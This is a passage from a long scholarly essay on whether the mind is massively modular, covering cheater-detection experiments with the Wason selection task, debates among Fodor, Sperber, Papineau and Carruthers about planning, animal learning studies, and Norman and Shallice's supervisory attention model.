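Only a case of P without Q breaks the rule "if P then Q", so the right choice is P and not-Q. When the rule is about letters and numbers, most people choose P alone, or P and Q. They do much better with a rule such as "if a person is drinking beer, then he must be over 20 years old". They check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, and ignore the Coke drinker and the twenty-five-year-old.

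Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that the drinking rule activates a procedure for catching cheats. People cannot sustain exchanges of favours unless they can detect those who take a benefit without paying for it, so natural selection should have produced a mechanism for detecting them. Her review of earlier studies supported this proposal. Performance improved substantially in all sixteen experiments that used rules about earning a benefit. Of the nineteen experiments that used other everyday rules, three found a substantial effect, two found a weak effect and fourteen found none.

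An obvious rival explanation for those results was that people reason better about familiar things. Cosmides therefore invented rules that no subject could have met before, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one accompanying story, cassava was a rationed benefit that men had to earn, and the tattoo was the requirement for eating it. In another, the same rule was only a description. Tattooed men lived in a different place from the others, and perhaps everyone ate what grew nearby.

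She ran two experiments, each with 24 Harvard undergraduates. Every student solved four problems: an unfamiliar exchange, an unfamiliar description, a familiar rule about transport and an abstract rule. In the first experiment, 75 per cent chose P and not-Q for the unfamiliar exchange. The second experiment replaced the law about exchange with a private bargain between two people, and only 25 per cent chose those cards for the unfamiliar description. In both experiments, students chose P and not-Q more often for the unfamiliar exchange than for the unfamiliar description, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

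These results could still mean that exchange helps people think logically. To separate logic from cheater detection, Cosmides reversed the rule. A tattooed man who does not eat cassava breaks the reversed rule, but he isn't cheating, because he has only gone without a benefit he earned.

| Rule | Cards that logic requires | Cards that could reveal a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| If a man eats cassava, he has a tattoo | Eats cassava; no tattoo | Eats cassava; no tattoo |
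| If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava | Has a tattoo; does not eat cassava | Eats cassava; no tattoo |

The paper included eight tests designed to separate Cosmides's theory from its rivals, and she reports that all eight supported it. Several of the tests used reversed rules. The students kept looking for cheats even when this made their answers logically wrong, which is good evidence that they were not simply applying logic to the sentence in front of them.

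In a 2006 paper on modularity, Barrett and Kurzban describe a related result. Given the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension, people who imagine themselves as workers look for employers who withhold earned pensions, while those who imagine themselves as employers look for workers who collect unearned ones.

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a less specialised mechanism, a general scheme that people learn for permissions of every kind, whether or not anyone gains a benefit. When they tested a rule with almost no content, that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P, 61 per cent of participants chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission problem restated its rule in other words, and that everyone has many memories of preconditions but almost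 none of lettered cards.

*A cheater-detection module?* attributes the difference to the kind of rule. People usually fail when they check whether a rule describes the facts, and succeed when they check whether people are doing what they *must*. Cosmides's cassava rule contained "must" in both stories, so the word alone can't explain the difference. But only one story made it an obligation, which is why this explanation fits her first experiment about as well as cheater detection does.

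*Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* goes further, concluding that Cosmides's hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested" because researchers have relied almost exclusively on one puzzle. By contrast, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* concludes that a twenty-year programme of experiments, taken together, rules out every known alternative.

Even if Cosmides is right about what people look for, the experiments do not show whether a module is responsible. Woodward and Cowie point out that the experiments show a difference in performance between types of rule. They do not show that the mechanism responsible is encapsulated, has its own evolutionary history or can break down independently. Samuels's general reasoner could produce the same choices if it had a body of knowledge about exchange and cheating.

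The evidence for modules from brain damage is disputed. Carruthers cites a person who lost the ability to reason about social contracts but could still reason about danger, but the encyclopedia notes that such losses come with other social impairments. Samuels adds that even a loss limited to social-contract reasoning would not prove that a module exists, because damage to a body of knowledge can produce the same symptoms as damage to a module.

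His example is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. Autistic adults often have difficulty with this even when their IQ is in the normal range, whereas people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely pass with IQs in the 50s and 60s. This could mean that a module for understanding other minds is damaged in autism and intact in Williams syndrome. But people with Williams syndrome fail harder tasks about other minds, either because the module is partly damaged or because their knowledge of other minds is intact but their general reasoning is weak.

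### The routing problem

Cosmides expected the cheater-detection procedure to operate whenever a person recognises a situation as a social exchange. Fodor (2000) argued that the mechanism that recognises social exchanges must be less specialised than the procedure it triggers.

In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban recount Fodor's example. Suppose one module handles only triangles and another only squares. Something must examine each shape and send it to the right module. Since it accepts both triangles and squares, it is less specialised than either module. If a further mechanism decides what reaches this sorter, that mechanism must be more general still. A mind with modules for every subject would therefore need at least one mechanism that could accept anything.

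Even if Fodor is right, the mechanism at the end of his chain would fall short of a central controller. It would sort inputs of every kind, but it would not have to plan or choose what the creature does.

In 2005, the anthropologist Clark Barrett argued that mental modules do not need a separate mechanism to direct information to them. Fodor had assumed that information travels down fixed channels, so something must choose the channel. Barrett suggested that modules could instead share a common pool of information, with each one processing whatever matches its requirements. Enzymes in a cell do this. Many kinds float among the same molecules, and each binds only to those that fit its shape. Eyes and ears also work this way, since both are exposed to light and sound but nothing has to direct the light to the eyes.

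Barrett's proposal stops the regress, but each module must now recognise its own inputs. This is easy enough for triangles. To recognise an exchange in the cassava story, however, a mechanism must work out that cassava is a benefit and a tattoo is the requirement for getting it, even though the same two things meant something quite different in the other story. Either the cheater module does this interpretation itself, or other mechanisms have already done it and put the result into the pool. The comparison with enzymes explains how a finished description could reach the right module, but not how the mind produces that description.

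Several modules may also fit the same situation. Papineau's primate could be hungry and in danger, with one apple within reach to eat or throw. Soar's rules also fired without anything assigning them work, but the program needed a decision procedure to choose among their proposals.

Sperber's proposal deals with this more directly. Every module with a suitable input is ready to run, but they must compete for limited mental resources. He imagines waking up and seeing that the street is wet. Normally he would infer that it has been raining. But the council washes the street on the first of every month, and today is the first. The wet street and the date together make his belief about street-washing more salient, so the mechanism that uses this belief is more likely to get resources, without a supervisor deciding that the date is relevant. As a result, he doesn't conclude that it has rained.

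Sperber's proposal sets priorities without an arbitrator, and these priorities change with the situation, unlike the fixed ones in Brooks's robots. The proposal will work well only if salience is a reliable guide to what matters. In his example it is, because a stored belief already links the date to the wet street. In Fodor's hardest cases, such as botany and astronomy, nobody has yet made the link.

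Sperber suggests that a subtler factor, *relevance*, could do better than salience. An inference is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes. But a system cannot measure how much an inference will change beliefs before making it, so it would have to rely on signs of relevance that take little computation to detect. Sperber does not specify these signs, and he calls his own proposal vague.

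Neither reply explains how modules combine their information into a plan. Woodward and Cowie consider two possibilities. One is a fixed hierarchy in which each module passes its output to the next, which they think is too rigid for human behaviour. The other is a module that collects the others' outputs, selects the relevant ones, chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. They argue that this module would be equivalent to Fodor's central system and would have the same problem of searching through everything. They overlook the kind of competition Sperber describes, in which nothing collects the outputs. But competition only selects a winner, and a primate that must shake the tree to get something to throw has to combine two pieces of knowledge.

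Carruthers argues that the language faculty combines the outputs of different modules. His evidence comes partly from experiments on how animals and people find their bearings. Rats that have seen food in one corner of a rectangular box, and then been disoriented, search that corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often. The two corners have the same shape, and the rats ignore smells or patterns on the walls that would distinguish them. Children under about six do the same in a room with one coloured wall. Adults combine the shape with the colour, but not while they are repeating speech aloud. Repeating a rhythm does not have this effect.

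These results suggest that language helps adults combine the two kinds of information. They are much weaker evidence that language performs the other functions Woodward and Cowie describe, such as selecting which outcome to pursue.

### Where the dispute is about words

A mechanism whose only function is to conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" does so whenever it receives them, whatever P and Q are about. Fodor, Sperber, and Barrett and Kurzban agree about what this mechanism does but disagree about whether it is a module. Fodor denied that it was one, because it works on every subject. Sperber considers it a perfect example of a module because it is a mental reflex, which will conclude "Q" even if the rest of the mind has evidence that Q is false. Barrett and Kurzban also call it a module, and add that it is specialised, because it accepts only representations of a certain form.

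Barrett and Kurzban define a module as a mechanism that evolved to perform a particular function. They think it unhelpful to ask whether a system is modular, and would rather ask what information it accepts and what it does with it. On their definition, even working memory, which briefly holds information about any subject, is a set of modules. A planner that could reason about anything would also qualify if planning was its function, and Carruthers calls his small planner a practical reasoning module. The claim that the mind consists wholly of modules is therefore compatible with both the existence claim and the generality claim.

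According to the encyclopedia, Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that the whole debate rests on this kind of confusion. They said that by "module" one side means a mechanism with a specialised function, while the other means a mechanism that works outside the influence of a central agent. Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity have also claimed that their modules are restricted in subject matter, a claim that could turn out to be false. This reply is persuasive, because the definition of "module" does not affect whether any single mechanism can combine a belief about wasps with one about apples.

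The change of definition also leaves the control claim open. A mechanism that evolved to select all of a creature's behaviour would be both a module in Barrett and Kurzban's sense and a central controller.

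## Planning as one mechanism among others: Papineau, Carruthers and the animal experiments, 1988–2017

Evolutionary psychologists often compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with separate tools for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and catching cheats. In *Human Minds*, Papineau complains that the comparison leaves out how anyone chooses an action. Cosmides and Tooby write of people and animals "deciding" what to do from the outputs of their modules, but the comparison includes no tool for making that decision.

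Papineau asks how information from several modules can combine in the choice of one action, which is a different question from Fodor's routing problem. His trip to the barber depended on facts about conversation, crowded trains and the weather, and separate mechanisms for each subject would not have produced the decision to walk. He therefore proposes an extra module for means-end reasoning, which would use information from the other modules without controlling them.

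Papineau also hoped to show that some power of this kind sets humans apart from other animals. He proposed several abilities as uniquely human, but found each of them in some other animal. These failures show how much an animal can do without a planner.

### Rats that pull a chain when thirsty

His first proposal was that other animals use an action to get a result only in circumstances where they or their ancestors have found that it works. Pavlovian conditioning refutes this. A hungry dog that has heard a bell before its meals will go to the feeding place at the sound of the bell alone, though doing so has never brought it any reward.

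Papineau regards this as a simple inference. The dog's tendency to approach food when hungry carries the information that approaching food leads to eating, because evolution or learning produced the tendency for that reason. The association between bell and food carries the information that food follows the bell. Together, the tendency and the association make the dog approach when the bell rings, without its brain needing anything resembling a sentence.

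The dog has only applied an old method in new circumstances. Rats can do more, as the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague G. Dawson showed in experiments published in 1988 and 1989. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action, say pulling the chain, produced a sucrose solution, and the other produced dry food pellets. Both foods relieve hunger. In separate sessions without the lever or chain, some rats had both foods while thirsty and others had them while hungry. Finally, the experimenters made the rats thirsty and gave them the lever and chain again. Neither produced anything this time, so the rats couldn't learn during the test which one was better for thirst.

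The rats that had drunk sucrose while thirsty favoured the chain, whether they had drunk it before or after learning to pull the chain. The other rats did not, even if they had drunk water while thirsty.

Neither the rats nor their ancestors had ever quenched their thirst by pulling the chain. Dickinson concluded that the rats had stored, in something like sentences, the facts that the chain produces sucrose and that sucrose quenches thirst, and had inferred what to do. He had good reason to think the first fact was more than a habit. During training the sucrose was no more rewarding than the pellets, so it is hard to see why the rats would have formed a tendency to pull the chain for sucrose in particular.

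Papineau accepts that the rats made an inference but thinks they could have made it without sentences. He relies on *secondary reinforcement*, in which an animal comes to want something that regularly precedes a reward. If it always passes a certain landmark on the way to food, it starts to want to pass the landmark, and this can reward other behaviour even when no food follows. (The effect fades if food stops following altogether.)

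In the same way, the hungry rats would have acquired a desire for sucrose and a disposition to pull the chain when they had that desire. Drinking sucrose while thirsty then taught them to desire it when thirsty. In the test, thirst triggered the desire for sucrose, and the desire triggered pulling.

Rats also have to learn when a drink is worth less to them. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a sweet drink. They then let half the rats drink as much water as they wanted before a test in which the lever produced nothing. Of these rats, those that had previously tried the sweet drink when they weren't thirsty pressed only 40 per cent as often as in their last training session, while those that had tried it only when thirsty pressed 107 per cent as often.

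Lopez and colleagues tested 36 more rats with two actions, each of which produced a different drink. When the rats weren't thirsty, they cut back on the action that produced whichever drink they had previously tried in that state. A plain habit of pulling or pressing would not explain this, so the rats must have recorded which action produced which drink.

Both readings can accommodate these results. On Dickinson's, a rat that has never tried the drink in a certain state has no belief about its worth in that state. On Papineau's, nothing has yet linked the rat's desire for the drink to being thirsty. But the 107 per cent is hard to explain if the rat consults its present needs and works out what would satisfy them.

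The readings differ over what else a rat could do with its knowledge. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of the philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Papineau (2004) argues that if a rat's knowledge about a lever is a tendency to press it, the rat can use that knowledge only by pressing. A rat with a sentence-like belief might also use it to keep a thirsty rival away from the chain.

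Another of Dickinson's experiments shows how sophisticated the narrower kind of knowledge can be. Rats stop pressing a lever for food if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash comes before each extra delivery, they keep pressing, apparently because the flash accounts for the food that the lever did not produce. Sterelny comments that even these rats use what they know about causes only to press levers. Papineau agrees, and he also approves of Sterelny's explanation of the sucrose results, which relies on associations and a fairly fine-grained set of drives.

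The data are consistent with Dickinson's reading, but it credits the rats with more than the task requires. If linked dispositions are enough, an animal can combine two pieces of causal knowledge into a new way of reaching a goal without considering possible actions. That weakens the existence claim, because combining such knowledge was supposed to show that an animal plans.

### The apples again

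In the same way, an acquired desire for apples could lead Papineau's primate to shake the tree in response to a predator, if predators trigger that desire. They will do so once the primate has thrown apples at them and they have left. The desire could also be innate, and Papineau adds that selection could have produced it separately from the tendency to shake trees when wanting apples.

This solution works because the primate had already wanted apples. Suppose instead that it had once shaken a dead tree in play and brought down branches it had no use for. It would not have formed a desire for branches, so nothing would have rewarded the shaking. If it later found that a fallen branch drives off predators, it would want branches when threatened but have no disposition to shake the dead tree for them. A planner could still use what it had noticed in play, that shaking the tree brings down branches.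 Testing whether an animal can use facts that had no value to it when it learned them is therefore a better way to detect planning than the apple case.

Experiments with tools come close to the apples case. Great apes, rooks and New Caledonian crows have used one tool to get a second tool that they needed to reach food. But the trainers often taught the steps separately, so each step may have become rewarding in itself, like the landmark on the way to food. The first tool also often lay near the second, so an animal waving the first about might have dislodged the second by luck.

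### Quail that learn by watching

In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, a preprint subtitled "Why Animals Cannot Think", Papineau (2001) next proposed a different limit on what animals can do. He suggested that humans can learn a new means to an end by watching, whereas animals learn only from what they or their ancestors have done.

He illustrates the idea in *Human Minds* with a third-hand story that he does not offer as evidence. The trainers of a troop of monkeys in Puerto Rico sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire until they burst open, and the monkeys ate the flesh. One monkey somehow learned to put coconuts in the fire itself, but the others never did, even after that.

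Ordinary conditioning would leave them in this position. Reward strengthens what an animal has done, and a monkey watching a coconut burst has only been sitting there. It may learn to expect food when it sees somebody put a coconut in the fire, but that expectation will make it approach or salivate, not fetch a coconut. Papineau thinks conditioning is enough to explain many apparent cases of animals copying one another. When blue tits learned to open milk bottles in the 1940s, for example, a novice could have followed an expert to the bottles and then found out by trial and error how to get at the cream.

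The behaviour of Japanese quail is harder to explain away. *Rational or associative*, by Papineau and Heyes, describes a 1998 experiment by Akins and Zentall in which quail watched a trained bird work a lever by either pecking it or stepping on it. Half of the watchers saw the trained bird get food for this, and half saw it get nothing. When the watchers got access to the lever, those that had seen the bird get food tended to use the same method it had used. The others showed no sign of copying.

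A simple urge to copy can't explain this, because both groups saw the same movements. The watchers learned from another bird's reward, which Papineau had said only humans could do. The experiment was already three years old when his preprint appeared, and he had given up the claim by the time of *Human Minds*.

In a second study, Dorrance and Zentall found that quail copied only if they had been hungry while watching. Being hungry later, when they could peck or step themselves, was not enough. This is odd if the birds had stored the fact that pecking produces food, since they could have used it once they were hungry.

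Papineau had suggested that people learn from others through a kind of empathy, in which a hungry person who sees someone eat feels a faint version of the satisfaction. That feeling would reward an urge to copy, and if quail have the same capacity, it would operate only when they were hungry. Hungry birds may instead just pay more attention to anything involving food. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a third explanation, that the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself to hungry quail, like the landmark, because quail usually feed in company.

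Papineau and Heyes describe a then untried experiment to test whether the birds learn what each action produces. The birds would watch pecking earn one food and stepping earn another, equally good but different in appearance. Before getting access to the lever, they would eat their fill of one of the foods. If watching had only strengthened an urge to peck or step, this meal should make no difference to what they did. If they had learned which action produced which food, they should perform the action for the food they had just eaten less often.

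Even that result would not show that quail reason in sentences, because an association between an action and its outcome could also explain it. Papineau and Heyes conclude that asking whether an animal is rational or associative is a poor way to design experiments. It is more useful to ask what the animal can do with each piece of information it has. Saying that an animal reasons explains almost nothing unless we also say how and within what limits, so the same question applies to a planner.

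### New planning, old controls

Although none of Papineau's proposals about human uniqueness survived, he drew a general conclusion about how planning evolved. Natural selection usually makes small additions to a working system, each useful at the time, rather than replacing it. He therefore expects advanced planning to act through older systems of behavioural control, by changing the dispositions they already use.

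Elsewhere Papineau gives the example of somebody who decides to post a letter at the next post box. The decision links seeing a post box to posting the letter. When the box comes into view, that link can produce the action as a habit would, and the planner need not be active at that moment. Similarly, once Papineau has decided to walk to Camden for a haircut, he can leave most of the walking to routines he already had.

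This argument rests on how evolution usually works, not on an experiment on planning. It also weakens the control claim less than it may seem to, because a planner that could reset any disposition might in time determine most of what a creature does without directly producing any movement. To resist the control claim, Papineau must also hold that people plan only occasionally and that most dispositions come from something other than planning.

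### Carruthers's planner, step by step

Papineau calls for an extra module but does not specify how it works. Carruthers describes a small planner that fills this gap. It works back from the strongest desire, through if-then beliefs, to something the animal can do now. If the planner needs a belief that is not in memory, it can prompt other modules to supply one. If the step it needs is already happening or about to happen, it waits. How far ahead it can plan depends on *n*, the number of if-then beliefs it can chain together before it drops a desire and moves to the next.

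Suppose the primate's strongest desire is for the predator to leave. It believes that if it throws an apple, the predator will leave, and that if it shakes the tree, it can throw an apple. There are no apples on the ground.

With *n* set at one, the planner finds the first belief and a routine for throwing, but nothing to throw. Using the second belief would exceed its limit, so it stops looking for a way to make the predator leave. With *n* set at two, it also uses the second belief and finds that the primate knows how to shake trees and that one is within reach. The primate shakes the tree. When an apple falls, the planner runs again. The strongest desire is still for the predator to leave, and throwing is now possible.

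A hungry primate could get the same result with *n* set at one. After giving up on the predator, the planner would turn to the next strongest desire, which might be for food. The single belief that shaking the tree produces food would be enough to make the primate shake it. Once an apple had fallen, the predator would again be the most pressing matter, and the primate would throw the apple. An observer would wrongly credit it with a two-step plan. Feeding the primate beforehand would distinguish the two cases, because with *n* set at one it would then have no reason to shake the tree.

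The second belief is slightly artificial, because shaking a tree only gives the primate something to throw and doesn't cause it to throw anything. Carruthers's planner can't join two beliefs with an "and", so the second belief has to combine "there is an apple here" and "I throw it" in advance. A small repair would be to let the planner search for ways to bring about whatever circumstance is missing.

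Searching deeper also takes more computation. If ten stored beliefs lead to each outcome, the planner might have to examine 10 beliefs at a depth of one, 110 at a depth of two and 1,110 at a depth of three. The stopping rule limits this growth by preventing longer plans. Carruthers expects each part of the procedure to be computationally manageable, but admits that intuitions about this are unreliable and that he still needs to demonstrate it.

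He also thinks planners of roughly this sort could be very old. Desert ants track their direction from the nest using the time of day and the angle of the sun, and they use that information differently depending on whether they are carrying food home or going back for more. This shows that a tiny brain can combine a goal with a calculation, but not that ants chain one if-then belief to another.

Serving one desire at a time is a limitation. Sterelny points to sparrows that recruit others when they feed at a risky-looking site, so that hunger and fear of predators both influence their behaviour. Papineau suspects that all animals can do something like this, because one motive needs to control behaviour alone only when two motives call for incompatible actions. If he is right, the sparrow's planner, supposing it has one, cannot be the only thing selecting its behaviour.

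### From the small planner to human deliberation

People can weigh options and anticipate side effects, which the small planner cannot. Carruthers tries to build up to human planning without adding a general reasoner.

His first addition is mental rehearsal. Once the planner has found an action, it passes "suppose I do this" back to the other modules. Some predict further consequences. Others respond with desires or aversions, and the planner can monitor and add up the accompanying bodily reactions, which strengthens or weakens the original desire. A primate about to shake a tree with wasps in it might imagine the wasps coming out, feel alarm and leave the tree alone. Its knowledge of wasps would affect its choice even though the planner had not searched for that knowledge.

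Carruthers finds evidence of rehearsal in chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee that knows where some food lies may walk the other way and start digging. When a dominant one pushes it aside and takes over the hole, the first chimpanzee doubles back and eats the food. Carruthers thinks it must have predicted this, whether or not it understands what the other animal believes. He may be right, but it could also have learned the trick by luck, if it had once been pushed off a useless hole and then found food nearby. Stone tools from 400,000 years ago are better evidence, because to make them people had to plan several strikes ahead in material that never broke in quite the same way twice.

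The role he gives to bodily reactions gets some support from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the front of the brain, who could judge sensibly what to do but failed to act on their judgements. Damasio reported that one patient, Elliott, might spend up to half an hour thinking about an everyday choice without deciding. These cases suggest that good reasoning about means is not enough to produce action.

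Carruthers then adds the language faculty, which in his account combines the outputs of different modules. A person who silently says a sentence makes it available to the modules again, much as if somebody else had said it. This *inner speech* allows thinking to proceed in cycles. Another mechanism generates new possibilities from past associations and weak analogies, and the person can rehearse those too. These additions hardly change the planner itself, but they give it far more input.

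Language also helps with weighing one end against another. The small planner selects the strongest desire. A person who wants both a haircut and a morning in bed can imagine each in detail and see which is more appealing, or can turn the desires into descriptions, "a haircut would be good" and "staying in bed would be good", and apply a belief about which kind of thing matters more. Such thinking may then direct attention to the haircut, so that the planner receives only one candidate.

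Such thinking ends in a belief, but the planner works from desires. To solve this problem, Carruthers proposes that people have an innate desire to do whatever they judge best. Alternatively, they may turn "this would be best" into "this is what I must do", which activates modules that evolved to deal with obligations and that normally produce a desire to comply.

His account neatly explains weakness of will. Philosophers have long wondered how somebody can sincerely judge one action best and then do another. If the judgement is only a belief that usually produces a desire, it may fail to produce one, or produce one that is too weak. Suppose Papineau judges that he should set out for Camden now but wants to stay in bed. If the desire to stay in bed is stronger, the planner works out how to satisfy it, which may include planning how to have breakfast brought to him there.

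In Carruthers's account, a standing desire to do what is best is one desire among many, and others sometimes outweigh it. Although its presence in every situation could support the unity claim, it has little content of its own, because what a person judges best depends on norms, memories and imagined reactions that vary with the occasion. A person built this way would have a general planner and a tendency towards consistency, but no single stable set of goals controlling what they do.

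### Whether the central system has come back under another name

Because the planner can take in beliefs about any subject, a follower of Fodor could object that it is the central system Carruthers rejected, now called a module.

Carruthers replies that a mechanism counts as a module because of how little it can do and how little information it can use while it works, not because its subject matter is narrow. His planner can do little more than follow and shorten chains of if-then beliefs, and a belief that doesn't fit somewhere in the chain doesn't affect the planner. The planner could also have its own evolved function and place in the brain, and damage could remove it while leaving the rest of the mind intact.

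This reply succeeds for the small planner. Fodor's central system could use any belief in reasoning about any question, and could assess how well a belief fitted with all the rest. The small planner does neither. If Papineau had heard of a planned march through Camden, the planner would not use the news unless he already had a belief linking marches to getting his hair cut.

That is also why the small planner can't account for what people do. To extend it, Carruthers relies on a mechanism that finds remote analogies and on a preference for sentences that are consistent, simple and unifying. Remote analogies were Fodor's reason for saying that any belief could bear on any other, and the preference was his reason for saying that beliefs are judged as a whole. Carruthers hopes to derive the preference from the principles people use to interpret speech and assess what others tell them, but those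 principles raise the same problem, because a listener may need almost anything he knows to judge whether a stranger's story is coherent and simple.

So the planner differs from the central system, but the processes that supply it now do much of the central system's work. Unlike Fodor, Carruthers offers a way to do this work in many short cycles instead of one enormous computation. He grants that he has provided only a sketch, and that his account of human thought needs a few components that are not modules.

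### Sterelny on culture

Carruthers and Papineau both assume that natural selection played a large part in producing the human planner. Sterelny is more doubtful about evolved mental mechanisms in general. According to Papineau, Sterelny accepts that language probably depends on an innate module but sees no need for similar modules for understanding other minds or living things. In Sterelny's view, natural selection gave humans flexibility in development. Children grow up among tools, stories, theories and people who show them how things are done, and he thinks this is enough to explain most distinctively human abilities.

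Papineau thinks there is more truth in this than in hard-line evolutionary psychology, but he objects that Sterelny presents a choice between genes and culture. If it was important for children to learn their group's knowledge of animals, selection should have favoured genes that helped them learn it quickly, while culture supplied the details. The resulting skill would depend on both genes and culture, so it would not be a fixed module.

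He also argues, more specifically, that planning required some biological change. Before planning evolved, genes and conditioning set all of an animal's dispositions to act. Planning is useless unless its conclusions can set new ones, and he can't see how a cultural invention could have given thought this new power over behaviour. This argument seems too quick, because people who could already act on spoken instructions from others had a route from words to behaviour, and they might have been able to use the same route by talking to themselves.

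Sterelny also asks when animals acquired information that they could use for more than one purpose, which any shared planner would need. A frog uses the sight of a passing fly only to snap at it, but a vervet monkey that recognises an eagle may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert. Sterelny suspects that information available for many uses may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's thoughts.

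Papineau proposes a different test. An animal passes if the same information leads it to behave differently under different motives. A monkey that goes to a tree for shade when hot and for fruit when hungry might pass, and so might a rat that responds to a bell by pressing a lever when hungry and pulling a chain when thirsty. He expects many animals to have this kind of flexible information about what is in front of them, but he thinks most animals' knowledge of what causes what remains tied to particular actions. A planner that chains causes together needs causal knowledge that is less tied to them, and he leaves open whether any non-human animal has it.

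### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Sperber, who had explained the choice between modules as a competition for mental resources, later developed a theory of reasoning with the psychologist Hugo Mercier. They presented it in a 2011 article and a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. They argue that the ability to produce and assess reasons evolved for communication. People use it to justify themselves, to persuade others and to judge whether others' arguments are good enough to accept. In their view, this ability is one module among many, and its subject matter is reasons.

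The theory is meant to explain why people reason badly alone. Somebody who wants to win an argument should look for points that support their own side and leave the objections to the opponent. That is a poor way to find the truth alone, but it can work well in a discussion where people criticise each other's reasoning.

Mercier and Sperber cite results on the abstract Wason selection task. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that only 9 per cent of 32 students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of 20 groups of five or six. If each student had a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, only about 40 per cent of such groups would have contained anyone who could, so discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

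This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but not that reasoning evolved for argument. A mechanism that evolved for thinking alone would also benefit from other people pointing out its mistakes. Group discussion does not always help, since people who already agree tend to become more extreme after talking. Mercier and Sperber can answer that nobody in such a group has a motive to find flaws in the shared view. That answer is consistent with their theory, but makes it harder to refute with any single result about groups.

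Critics also point out that people reason when they have nobody to persuade. Mercier and Sperber allow for this by using "reasoning" to mean only thinking about reasons as such, and attributing most other inference to other modules. The toolmaker who planned several strikes ahead was not reasoning in this sense unless he considered whether he had a good reason for each strike. Their theory could therefore be entirely right about argument even if planning, such as working out how to get to Camden, depends on Papineau's extra module or something like it.

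## How brains decide which mechanism acts, 1980–2026

Papineau adds a planner to the mind's other mechanisms but says little about how the brain decides whether the planner or a routine produces the next action. Psychologists studied this question through absent-minded mistakes and brain damage, and neuroscientists later studied it in rats that press levers. Their proposals range from a supervisor in the frontal lobes to no central controller at all.

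### Competing routines and a supervisor

People sometimes set off for the supermarket on a Saturday and end up at the office. According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, the psychologist Donald Norman wanted to explain slips like this, while his colleague Tim Shallice wanted to understand the odd behaviour of some patients with frontal-lobe damage. Norman and Shallice proposed one model to explain both in *Attention to Action* (1980).

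The basic unit of Norman and Shallice's model is the *schema*, a learned program for an action. The schema for driving a car activates others for steering, braking and overtaking, and these activate smaller ones. A schema's activation depends on the schema above it, on the person's motives, and on how well the situation matches the conditions that trigger it. Once its activation passes a threshold, the schema controls the relevant movements. Schemas that need the same limbs or mental resources inhibit one another, so a small lead tends to grow until one of them wins. Norman and Shallice call this competition *contention scheduling*. Compatible actions can still overlap, as when a typist's right hand moves towards the "y" of "very" while the left hand types the "v".

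Above the schemas is the *supervisory attentional system*. It can raise or lower a schema's activation, but it can't select a schema directly. William James described somebody who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. Suppose that the bedroom and the half-removed clothes give the bedtime schema 7 units of activation, and that the dinner schema has 5. If the supervisor adds 3 units to the dinner schema, the person dresses for dinner. If attention lapses, the extra units disappear and the bedtime schema wins. (One of the two psychologists had decided against another bite of a rich dessert, and ate it during just such a lapse.)

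Norman and Shallice think people need the supervisor to plan, to troubleshoot, to perform unfamiliar, dangerous or difficult actions, and to resist habit or temptation. In these cases the schema that would normally win is likely to be the wrong one. Contention scheduling can choose among schemas but can't combine information from several of them. The primate without a planner had the same limitation when it failed to shake the tree for ammunition.

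The supervisor is therefore a situation-triggered mechanism that can deal with any subject. If the model is right, the existence and generality claims are true, but the control claim is false, because many actions never involve the supervisor and a strong enough trigger can override it. *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment* still groups the model with theories of strict executive control, a label that fits only when the supervisor is active.

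Practice should reduce the need for supervision, and Norman and Shallice cite an experiment in which pianists played while doing a second task. The most competent pianist showed no interference between the two tasks. The others' performance suffered when they ran into technical emergencies in the music. This result fits the model, but it also fits any theory on which skilled actions take less effort.

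Cooper and Shallice, in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (2000), turned the lower half of the model into a computer program in which schemas arranged in a hierarchy compete to select routine actions. The 1980 paper did not specify the supervisor in comparable detail.

### What frontal damage does

If damage removed the supervisor, triggers and habits would control behaviour unopposed. Norman and Shallice expected that the patient would then be unable to stop an action when one schema was much stronger than its rivals, and easily distracted when several were about equally strong. Doctors had seen both problems in patients with frontal damage. The inability to stop appears in the Wisconsin card-sorting test, where such patients often go on sorting by colour after the examiner has changed the rule to shape and told them that they are wrong.

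*Utilisation behaviour*, which the neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983, is a more striking case. A patient who sees a glass or a pair of scissors picks it up and uses it without being asked. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reports that patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and say they wanted to use the object. On the supervisory account, seeing the scissors activates the cutting schema and nothing inhibits it.

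The evidence does not fit that explanation neatly. Iaccarino and colleagues list cases of utilisation behaviour with damage to the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, both deep in the brain, as well as to many parts of the frontal lobes. One research group placed objects near 60 neurological patients who were busy with something else, and none of them used the objects. When the examiner instead presented objects while patients described everyday activities, 12 of the 30 with frontal damage used them. Some patients with utilisation behaviour also perform normally on the Stroop test, in which they must name the ink colour of a printed word and ignore the word's meaning. A general failure to restrain strong responses should have impaired their performance.

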